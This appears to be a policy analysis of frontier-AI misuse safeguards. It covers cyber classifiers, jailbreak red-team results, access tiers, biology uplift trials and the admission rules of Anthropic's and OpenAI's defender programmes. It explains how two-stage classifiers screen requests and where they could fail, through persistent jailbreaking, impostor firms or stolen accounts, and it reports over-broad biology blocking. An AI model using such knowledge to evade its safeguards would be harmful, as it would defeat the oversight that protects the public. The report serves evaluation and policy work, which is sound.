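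Fort gave the eight models the single function that contained the flaw, and explained what the function did and which of its data came from the network. In some tests, the prompt also included a hint about the kind of mistake to look for. The models answered in one go, without using tools or running code.

Mythos Preview started from the whole program, so it had to choose which of thousands of functions to examine, follow data from one file to another, rule out false leads and confirm that the flaw was real. Giving a model the faulty function completes the first of these tasks and much of the second. Fort acknowledged this and called his results an upper limit on what the same models would achieve in an unaided search. He replied that good software can narrow the search before a model sees the code, and that both AISLE's system and Anthropic's do so. That is plausible, but he did not test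 whether small models inside such a system would have found these flaws.

A reader, Chase Brower, soon exposed another weakness when he gave the smallest model the repaired version of the FreeBSD function and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran both versions through most of his models, usually three times each. Every model found the flaw in the faulty code every time. On the repaired code, they wrongly reported a flaw in 13 of 19 runs, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all three of its runs. Models that labelled all code unsafe would also have scored eight out of eight on the original test. These models did better than that, since they explained the flaw in the faulty code broadly correctly, but the original result alone made them look more reliable than they were.

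False alarms matter far more in a search than in a test on one function. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of which contains a serious flaw, and a model wrongly flags one safe function in ten. The model would flag about 1,000 safe functions along with the flawed one, and somebody would have to check them all.

Results varied on the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which is much subtler. GPT-OSS-120b identified the whole problem and proposed essentially the right fix, while Qwen3 32B classified the code as secure. But GPT-OSS-120b failed a simple exercise that Qwen3 32B usually got right. Larger models were also inconsistent. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that when the security company Vidoc tried to reproduce the OpenBSD result, Claude Opus 4.6 found the flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

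AISLE has better evidence than this experiment for its claim about systems. In a comment on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort pointed out that his firm had found six confirmed flaws in the widely used program curl after Mythos had scanned it and found one. But AISLE's working system uses a range of models, including Anthropic's, so its successes don't show what a small open-weight model can do.

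A fairer comparison would test different models in the same system. Anthropic tested three of its own models this way, with their safeguards off.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw in an open-source program, without hints about where it is | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Writing a full exploit for Firefox 147 | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Completing a multi-stage operation (nine CyScenarioBench challenges) | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

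The choice of model made a large difference on every task. Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was still well behind at exploiting them. Fort described a similar gap. He argued that cheap models can already do much of the analysis, but accepted that a model like Mythos was distinctly better at inventing difficult exploits. None of the models he tested reproduced what he considered the most creative step in the FreeBSD exploit, though several suggested alternatives, which he did not try. He thought this gap mattered little because defenders seldom need a complete exploit. Attackers do need one, so his results weaken the case for restricting the use of models to find flaws much more than the case for restricting their use to develop exploits.

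### How one model becomes Fable and Mythos

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so the difference between them depends on the safeguards. For cybersecurity, Anthropic checks requests in two stages. First, a probe, a small detector that uses little compute, screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity. It passes anything suspicious to a larger classifier, which determines whether to block the exchange, partly based on the probe's result. Because few conversations reach the second stage, Anthropic can use a slower and more careful check there.

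At launch, flagged requests, including attempts at distillation, went to the fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk ones. Anthropic's figures largely support this for writing exploits, where Opus 4.8 succeeded about a tenth as often as Mythos 5, but not for multi-stage operations, where Opus 4.8 with its safeguards off completed about half as many as Mythos 5. Protection against multi-stage operations therefore depends on Opus 4.8's own safeguards as well as its weaker abilities.

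Anthropic estimated that fewer than 5 per cent of sessions would trigger a fallback, so more than 95 per cent would run entirely on Fable 5. On that estimate, most customers would rarely notice the safeguards. The estimate does not measure how well the safeguards work, because a classifier that never triggered would leave every session unaffected. Judging a classifier requires knowing the share of harmful requests it catches and the share of legitimate security work it blocks.

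Anthropic expected about 85 per cent fewer safeguard interventions on Opus 5 than on Fable 5, according to SecurityWeek, partly because it let all Opus 5 users search source code for flaws. It later did the same with Fable 5.1.

The best evidence on the first number comes from people whom Anthropic hired to find ways around the safeguards, known as jailbreaks. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours on Opus 5 and completed one of the harmful tasks, with a method that Anthropic did not expect to work widely on other tasks. 10a Labs spent around 16 hours and completed none. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 150 attempts at each task and also completed none. Anthropic's own automated attacker rarely succeeded, even though it could send up to 400 requests, see which ones the system blocked, and go back to try something else.

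These tests suggest that an amateur with only a few hours would be unlikely to get far. They are less reassuring about a criminal group or a state, which could spend thousands of hours and would not report what it found. Anthropic says it does not expect the classifiers to be perfectly robust.

The classifiers matter more now because the public models have become so capable. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model equalled or beat the restricted Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the document. When tested as a programming and computer-use agent without the extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison. Unverified customers therefore have a model as strong as the restricted one, and the classifiers are the main barrier to using its dangerous abilities.

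### The test of the access tiers

In October, when Anthropic divided its Cyber Verification Program into tiers, it tested whether the safeguards treated each tier differently. It used CyScenarioBench, a benchmark by the security company Irregular in which a model must plan and carry out a multi-stage operation. The simulated networks include monitoring that responds to intruders and employees with varying security awareness. Irregular wrote the scenarios from scratch and keeps them private, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

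Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* gives the results of a test in which Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten challenges with each set of safeguards.

| Safeguards | Attempts blocked | Attempts that succeeded | Attempts that failed without a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 | 16 |

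Without verification, the safeguards blocked every attempt at the first prompt. With Defense Access, which covers work such as investigating incidents and analysing malicious software, they intervened at some point in 46 attempts. With Red Team Access, which is for authorised penetration testing, they never intervened, and the model's success rate was 68 per cent. Its success rate without safeguards was almost the same, at 67.6 per cent, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

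The tiers therefore separate users, since one model ranged from no successes to its full ability depending only on the account's permissions. Results in the middle tier were much closer to those in the public setting than to those in the unrestricted one. The safety argument requires that a developer can give penetration testers a dangerous capability without giving it to everyone, and these results support that technical claim.

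Fifty attempts are a small sample, however. Even if the attempts were independent, blocking all 50 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6 per cent. They were not fully independent, because they were repeated attempts at only ten challenges.

The four successes with Defense Access deserve more attention than the 50 blocks. CyScenarioBench measures attacks, which this tier does not cover, so ideally no attempt would have succeeded. Every attempt that the safeguards did not block succeeded. If each new attempt had the same 8 per cent chance of success, someone who made ten would have a 57 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure could be much lower, since the four successes may all have come from one or two challenges, and a run of blocked attempts could lead Anthropic to close the account.

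The test also did not measure how well the middle tier serves defenders. It gave the model attacks to carry out, and safeguards that block most attacks could block either a little or a lot of permitted work. Anthropic warns approved users that they may still run into blocks on work their tier allows. It would have to run the same comparison on ordinary defensive tasks to find out how often this happens.

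The published results are too limited to show that Anthropic can safely share advanced cyber skills with more defenders, although ETV Bharat reports that they gave the company confidence that it can. They cover the benchmark's own challenges, with no reported attempt to disguise a harmful request or spread an operation over several accounts, as a determined attacker would. The evidence on such tactics comes from the hired testers, who worked on Opus 5 before the tiers existed.

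The test also assumed that each account belonged in its tier. An impostor who obtained Red Team Access, or a criminal who stole an approved tester's login, would have had the same 34 successes in 50. The classifiers no longer block such an operation at that tier, so stopping it depends on the admission check, the security of the approved accounts, and Anthropic's ability to notice misuse in its records and cut off access, none of which a benchmark of the model can measure.

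## Trials of whether AI helps people do dangerous biology

Testing a model alone reveals less about its danger in biology than in hacking, because a person still has to do the laboratory work. Researchers have used three kinds of study, each to answer a different question.

Benchmarks test what a model knows by comparing its answers with those of experts. Written-plan studies test whether people can get useful knowledge out of the model, by comparing plans or solutions written by people who have it with those written by people who don't. Laboratory trials test whether the model's advice improves people's work with real cells and equipment. A model can score well on a benchmark and still be little help to a novice who doesn't know what to ask. Even with an excellent plan, a novice can fail in the laboratory, for example by contaminating the cells.

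### The comparison group

The uplift a study finds depends on what help the comparison group, the people without the model, can use. In most studies they have the internet but no AI. Suppose 10 per cent of people complete a task with the internet alone, 14 per cent with a free open-weight model and 15 per cent with a new restricted model. The new model's uplift is 5 percentage points over the internet but only 1 point over the open-weight model. The 5-point figure measures what AI as a whole has added, while the 1-point figure is closer to the marginal risk of releasing the new model.

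Internet-only groups are also becoming artificial, because researchers now have to block or avoid the AI summaries in search results, which few people would do at home. Results also depend on who takes part, how long they have and what they have to do. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, people who rely on these studies often make judgements without knowing clearly where a study's assumptions stop holding. The word "uplift" can hide these differences between studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label for studies because it doesn't specify the design, the quantity measured or the direction of the effect.

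### Knowledge tests and written plans

OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Open-weight models now beat experts on similar tests, so restricting a new chatbot can't make that kind of knowledge scarce again. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models, including its own Beam, on a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens. They scored between 48 and 61 per cent, against a reference score of 31 per cent for experts.

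Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether novices can use the knowledge in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of tests, the longest of which allowed up to 13 hours. One group could use several AI models from the first half of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. The other group had only the internet.

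Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without AI to over 17 per cent with it, a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer. The effect is still large, though only ten people answered the knowledge questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47, who could program, typically did one longer task each.

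Novices with AI scored 41 per cent on the test about human pathogens, ahead of experts who had only the internet. On a molecular biology test they scored 25 per cent, about half what the best model scored alone, so they did not get all they could from the models. AI gave no advantage on a long virology task, where the group without it scored 58 per cent and the group with it 53. Everyone doing that task had received the key scientific paper, which left less for AI to find. AI may therefore have helped on other tasks partly by finding and digesting sources. The virology result is less certain than the others, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

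About 90 per cent of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues took this to mean that safeguards hardly hinder misuse. But the participants were answering test questions about dual-use biology, many of which a well-designed safeguard might allow, so the finding is weaker evidence of how safeguards handle explicit requests for help with a weapon.

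Other researchers have asked people to plan an attack. Chan and colleagues cite two early examples, an OpenAI evaluation of GPT-4 with 100 participants and an exercise by the research organisation RAND. Neither found that AI gave participants a statistically significant advantage over using the internet.

Amazon later ran a much larger study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 527 non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and assigned about 140 to biology. Some used internet search, some used an unnamed model that Amazon had not yet released, and some planned with search on the first day and revised with the model on the second. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which the model had helped with.

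The researchers decided in advance that uplift would count as material only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least 10 per cent of the grading scale, both for people starting from scratch and for people revising a plan. The model's uplift in biology did not meet this standard, although experts rated its instruction as expert-level in 19 per cent of cases. Its uplift for radiological weapons did, so Amazon retrained the model, strengthened its filters and repeated the test until the uplift fell below the threshold. Requiring material uplift for both groups guards against false alarms, but it can also miss real uplift, because a model that greatly helped people starting from scratch but did nothing for people who already had a plan would not meet the standard.

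Reflection AI compared its model, Beam, with the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 instead of with the internet. Twenty people without scientific backgrounds, ten with each model, had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a known pandemic virus. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85 per cent of that group's combined points.

Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. Without an internet-only group, the trial could not measure uplift over the internet, though the scores of zero show that most novices made no progress in five hours. The score of 56 is harder to dismiss, because an attack needs only one capable attacker. If one novice in ten can get that far, a median of zero hides the person who matters most. Also, when each open-weight model is compared only with its rivals, many small increases can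 add up without anyone measuring the total.

### Trials in real laboratories

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had no experience of laboratory biology. Over about three days, each had to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use ChatGPT o1, a model from late 2024.

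Three of the five with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance alone would give the AI group a lead at least that large about a quarter of the time. The second attempts are hard to interpret because an expert first helped anyone who was stuck. After those attempts, four of the five with AI had finished. The paper reports three of five for the group without AI, but the individual results it describes add up to only two.

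Romero-Severson and colleagues argued that trials like theirs will rarely be large enough to reach statistical significance, and that researchers should focus on recording where people get stuck and how AI helps. For example, the first version of ChatGPT they tried, which could handle video and audio, often told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI. The AI group had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

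Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no instruction in biology. They had to work out the methods themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks ranged from measuring liquids accurately to producing a harmless virus, and together they represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

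The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.759). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

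A later analysis pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate reduction in success to more than a doubling. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main measure. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the steps of most tasks, which Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes as a positive trend.

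Participants' habits help explain the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, probably because handling and sterile technique are easier to learn by watching someone. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and novices would have struggled to notice. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. However, people who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

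The trial was easier than a real project in some ways, because participants had a working, fully stocked laboratory and never had to join the steps into one process. But it may also understate what AI can do now, since most of the models are at least a year and a half old and the participants were novices. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training may gain more from AI because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

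Lack of practical skill may also become less of a barrier. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which a laboratory robot correctly assembled DNA by following instructions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They also cite an analysis arguing that researchers exaggerate the importance of hands-on skill and that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from commercially made DNA.

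In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Hong and colleagues' upper limit of 2.62 is about half that uplift. If the two measures are comparable, the trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices fivefold uplift, though it could not rule out twofold uplift.

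### What developers report about newer models

Developers can test a model before release, but they don't always publish enough detail for outsiders to check the result. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), its assessments show that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, meaning capabilities they could not find elsewhere. The statement gives no effect size, number of participants or comparison group.

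Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports trials with 33 biologists trained to PhD level. Those with access to a model scored 0.64 out of 1 on written protocols, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable. The result suggests that access to a model considerably improves experts' written plans, but it does not show what they would achieve in a laboratory.

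Other published results are companies' judgements of their models against their own thresholds. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) summarises several. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons, but fell short of the threshold for helping experts develop new ones. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as having "High" biological capability. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level but still added precautions. Each company defines its levels differently, so these ratings can't show which model gives the most uplift.

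The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, concludes that AI can probably help substantially more with weapons development than the internet alone, but that larger studies are needed to confirm this. Its strongest evidence from a study of people was Anthropic's own test of Claude Opus 4, which used harmless tasks as stand-ins for acquiring a weapon. The report does not include the results of Hong and colleagues' trial, which came out the same month. Those results would have supported the call for larger studies more than the conclusion that AI can help substantially.

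Some of the uncertainty would remain even with more funding. A researcher who tests whether AI helps people make a real weapon may break national security laws or the treaty banning biological weapons, so most studies use harmless substitutes. Governments classify relevant data, and companies withhold some results because publishing them could help an attacker. Most evaluations test one model at a time, while an attacker could combine several. The studies could therefore underestimate or overestimate the risk.

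### Restricting access before uplift is proved

OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that added safeguards in 2025 without proof of uplift. OpenAI called its decision precautionary because it lacked "definitive evidence". Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the relevant threshold.

Hong and colleagues' trial shows why it can be reasonable to restrict a model before a trial finds a statistically significant effect. Suppose a model doubles a novice's odds of success, and its developer will restrict it only after a statistically significant result. A trial with a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect would miss it nearly two times in three, and the developer would then release the model without restrictions. That error rate is high when the possible harm is an epidemic, and keeping a narrow set of requests restricted while better evidence comes in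 would do much less harm.

The objection is that "we cannot rule it out" may be impossible to disprove. If a trial finds no effect, the developer can answer that it was too small, that the participants were novices or that the models were old, all of which are true of Hong and colleagues' trial. A trial that found an effect would also support the restriction, so both outcomes would lead to the same policy. The developer often designs the test and decides how much of it to publish, and may also have commercial reasons to limit access.

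Here too, a developer can answer by saying in advance what would end the restriction. For instance, it could promise to lift a safeguard if a trial of people with some biological training showed, with 95 per cent confidence, that those using its model were less than 1.5 times as likely to succeed as those using the best open-weight model. A small trial that found no significant difference would not be enough, because its range of uncertainty would be too wide, but a large trial could show whether the condition was met.

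Gupta and colleagues set measurable criteria in advance, and their radiological result shows that a developer's own test can produce a result unfavorable to its model. But their rule requires proof of uplift before restricting a model, so a trial too small to detect any would clear it. Under the precautionary rule, the same trial would keep the model restricted. A company that wants to release its model under the first rule, or restrict it under the second, could therefore do so by running a poor trial, which is a reason to have an independent body approve the design.

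Anthropic's claim about Fable 5 is easier to test than "we cannot rule it out" because Anthropic says that significant uplift is possible. Outsiders could check the claim if they had a version of the model without the biology safeguards and knew what Anthropic counted as significant.

### Whether restrictions can be narrow

The case for precaution depends on blocking dangerous requests without blocking the rest of biology. The BioTIER benchmark tests whether models do this. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts. Marshall and colleagues divided the prompts into three sets, each with its own rule about who should get an answer.

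| Set | Content | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | A very small body of knowledge that could help someone cause a catastrophe | 249 | Only biosecurity specialists, after additional vetting |
| Biomedical dual-use research | Legitimate research methods with notable potential for misuse | 149 | Verified scientists |
| Related Biology | Harmless biology, including general questions about risky subjects | 144 | Everyone |

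The prompts vary in tone and wording, so a model can't score well just by refusing every prompt that contains an alarming word. Reflection AI ran the benchmark on the same 13 open-weight models, treating every user as a member of the general public. Muse Glimmer refused 77 per cent of the requests in the two restricted sets, Beam 65 per cent and GPT-OSS-120B 61 per cent. None of the other ten refused more than 36 per cent. All 13 models answered at least 97 per cent of the harmless questions.

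The strictest models were therefore almost as helpful with harmless biology as the most permissive ones, which is good evidence that restrictions need not cover the whole subject. However, the test used single, direct requests, so it did not show whether a determined user could get around the refusals. It also did not measure how much the refusals would hinder professionals. Beam refused 67 per cent of the prompts about dual-use research, which is right for an anonymous user but wrong for a verified virologist. Only a developer that controls access can tell these users apart and so apply all three rules.

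Anthropic's first safeguards for Fable 5 were much broader than BioTIER recommends. Anthropic says it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It then rewrote the rules that define which biology is harmful, asked experts to comment on them and retrained the classifier. These changes cut biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August.

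If the new classifier still catches the dangerous requests, at least 85 per cent of what the old one blocked did not need blocking. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but it gives no rate. The reduction also does not show how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes. Suppose the old classifier had blocked 1,000 requests, of which 50 were dual-use. The new one would block 150, and even if it caught all 50, two-thirds of its blocks would be mistakes.

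The classifier is deliberately designed to flag some requests that are very likely harmless but close to dangerous ones, as a safety margin. The August update helped patients, students and doctors most, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic has since set up an access programme for those users, which it says it developed with the US government.

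### Specialised design tools

Specialised biological design tools, which can predict how a change will affect a molecule or propose new molecules, seldom have built-in safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3 per cent had any. The rest are not necessarily dangerous, since a tool that only predicts the shape of a protein may not need safeguards. But the assessment of 57 advanced tools that Chan and colleagues cite found no correlation between how useful a tool would be for misuse and how easy it is to obtain, so developers are evidently not restricting the riskier tools more tightly.

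AI models are also getting better at biological design. Researchers have used Evo and Evo 2, two models trained on DNA, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. No published study has yet reported making and testing a new human pathogen designed by AI.

Evo 2's developers tried to limit misuse by training the model without data on viruses known to infect humans. Other researchers later trained it further on 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity.

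Restricting general chatbots doesn't remove biological design tools, but it can affect who can use them. Many of these tools are hard for beginners to use. General-purpose AI agents can now run them in response to ordinary written requests, and developers are building chat interfaces into the tools themselves. A chatbot's developer can block it from operating a design tool for a dangerous purpose, which would hinder a novice much more than a specialist who can run the tool directly.

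## Who is admitted, and on what terms

No matter how precise its classifier is, a developer still has to decide which users may make the requests that the classifier blocks for everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI publish much of what they require of applicants, particularly in cybersecurity. These rules show which risks each company set out to control, but not how carefully its staff check applications or how many impostors get through.

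### Anthropic's three cyber tiers

Before October 2026, Anthropic gave cyber defenders access through two programmes. Project Glasswing gave chosen organisations a Mythos model. The Cyber Verification Program took applications from anyone with a legitimate defensive purpose, but according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, it was for the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announces a single programme with three tiers, all including the company's most capable models. Glasswing members moved to the top tier and, according to Help Net Security, needed no new approval for the models they already used.

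A customer's tier therefore determines what they may do with a model, not which model they get. Anthropic publishes these terms:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, simulated attacks, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
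| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main proof | Identity or business check, description of the work | Evidence of an established testing team | Authority to test such systems, and details of work that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Anthropic expects most power companies and hospitals to apply for Defense Access, since they mainly need to protect their systems. Specialized Access is for teams that attack such systems with permission, and running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify a company for it. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government.

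To get Red Team Access, a company's in-house team must show that its employer takes security seriously. It can do this with a current security certificate or a bug bounty scheme (which pays outsiders for reporting flaws) that has run for at least a year. The team must also name its leader and provide evidence of skill, such as professional certificates, published research or a redacted test report.

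Account security gets stricter with each tier. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication, so a password alone is not enough to sign in. Customers must also replace their API keys, the codes that let their software use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will require sign-in credentials that a fake website can't capture, and will no longer allow long-lived keys. Red Team Access adds background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections. Specialized Access adds a single company-wide sign-in system and protection against malicious software on every device.

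Anthropic gives conflicting instructions on API keys for the two upper tiers. Its application checklist requires customers to replace the keys every seven days, but its set-up instructions require customers to turn them off. Anthropic also enforces some requirements more directly than others. A workspace, the part of an account where a team uses the model, stays inactive until its settings comply, but for background checks Anthropic only asks the organisation to attest to them.

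The limits of 75 and 25 users look more like a security measure than a way to save computing power. One person can run many copies of a model at once, so capping the number of people would save little, and Anthropic sets no default cap on the tier that probably has the most users. A cap does reduce the number of people who could misuse the model and the number of accounts worth stealing. Every administrator counts towards the limit, and an organisation that exceeds it loses access in all its workspaces until it removes someone.

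In all three tiers, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The last rule applies only to people who disclose that purpose. For Red Team users, Anthropic also keeps automatic blocks on some of the most destructive actions, including deploying ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay.

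By default, Anthropic retains customers' data in every tier, and people can review activity that its automated systems flag. Amazon's Bedrock platform doesn't yet support such reviews, so most Bedrock customers can't join. But organisations already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal work. Anthropic plans to let eligible companies store the records on infrastructure they control, and says automated monitoring would still run on those records. Until then, Anthropic has less evidence about what these exempt customers do than about what an individual researcher on a monthly subscription does.

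### A small testing firm applies

A penetration-testing firm with five employees would need Red Team Access, because Defense Access doesn't cover its main business. Anthropic accepts Red Team applications only from customers with an Enterprise or API account, so a Team subscription to Claude isn't enough.

Once the firm has the right account, its owner submits one application for everyone. She proves her identity, gives the firm's legal name, address and registration number, and attests to its security controls. For a five-person business, background checks and company-controlled devices may be a bigger burden than the application.

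Next, she has to show that the firm really does this work. Any one of the following is enough, if it is in the firm's own name:

- a listing as an organisation that can assign numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities
- full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association
- a recent credit in CVE for finding a vulnerability
- an accreditation for security testing, such as CREST or Britain's CHECK scheme

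Suppose the firm has none of these. The owner has found several vulnerabilities, but the catalogue credits her personally. Anthropic has another route for small firms. It requires a business registration at least a year old, public information about the firm's services and at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. The firm must also supply a client reference, a redacted contract or a redacted test report from the past 12 months. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

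Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but says high demand is making reviews take longer. While the firm waits, it gets Defense Access if it qualifies. This lets it analyse malicious software and confirm suspected flaws, but not carry out a full penetration test.

Even Red Team Access covers only the firm's own code, products and infrastructure, plus its independent vulnerability research. A penetration-testing firm is paid to attack its clients' systems, and for that work it needs a further approval for what Anthropic calls a managed service. The owner has to explain how the service works, who operates the model and what clients receive. The firm's staff must review everything before a client sees it, and clients can't prompt the model or read its raw answers. The further approval takes about a week, so the whole process would take about three weeks if the two approvals ran one after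 the other and both met their targets.

An outside testing firm has to go through this process even if its client already has approval. Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the firm apply.

These requirements establish that a firm exists and can do the work, but they are weaker evidence that it is honest. A patient criminal group could register a company, publish a website, wait a year and employ two certified testers. It would have more trouble getting a genuine client reference, but it could use a recent CVE credit instead. Such credits are easier to earn now that widely available models can find vulnerabilities. Anthropic says meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee approval, so its reviewers can reject a firm that looks suspicious on other grounds. Applicants also give Anthropic a name and a company registration, which may deter criminals who could otherwise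 pass.

### OpenAI's move to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. It is now part of Daybreak, the company's range of cybersecurity products, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers much the same defensive work as Anthropic's Defense Access. Daybreak Red is for advanced, authorised security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. Individuals can apply only for Blue, though OpenAI says some may have access to Red as an exception.

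Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI also varies the models for which each tier reduces refusals:

| Models | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier supported general models | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
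| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

A malware analyst who works alone can get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but not from the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Through Anthropic's Defense Access, the same analyst could use Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's most capable cyber model, for defensive tasks. OpenAI has some reason for caution, since GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every run. But its approach withholds help with defensive work as well as attacks. OpenAI says it is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue users too.

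OpenAI has also tightened its rules for individuals. In February the main requirement was proof of identity. Since 1 October, individuals have also needed a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that confirms a sign-in. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. Users who no longer have a qualifying key registered can lose access and have to verify their identity again. If they lose all their sign-in methods and use a recovery code, they have to wait 48 hours to get back into the account, which gives the real owner time to notice a thief.

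Once a customer is approved, the models respond differently only after an administrator enables Daybreak for particular people or projects and users select it for their requests. This lets a company limit the looser safeguards to staff who need them. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts API requests only from network addresses on an approved list, so someone who stole a key could not simply use it from another network.

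Joining OpenAI's Daybreak does not change whether a customer has zero data retention, but a project with zero retention must set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing before it can use GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic makes data retention a default condition of membership but allows exceptions, so its published rules depend more than OpenAI's on monitoring what approved users do.

### Which rules address which risks

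An admission system can fail if an impostor gets in, a thief takes over a genuine account, a customer passes access on to others, or an approved person misuses their access.

| Risk | Anthropic's main controls | OpenAI's main controls |
|---|---|---|
| False identity | Photo identification, and a business registration number and other evidence for organisations | Identity check for individuals, separate review for organisations |
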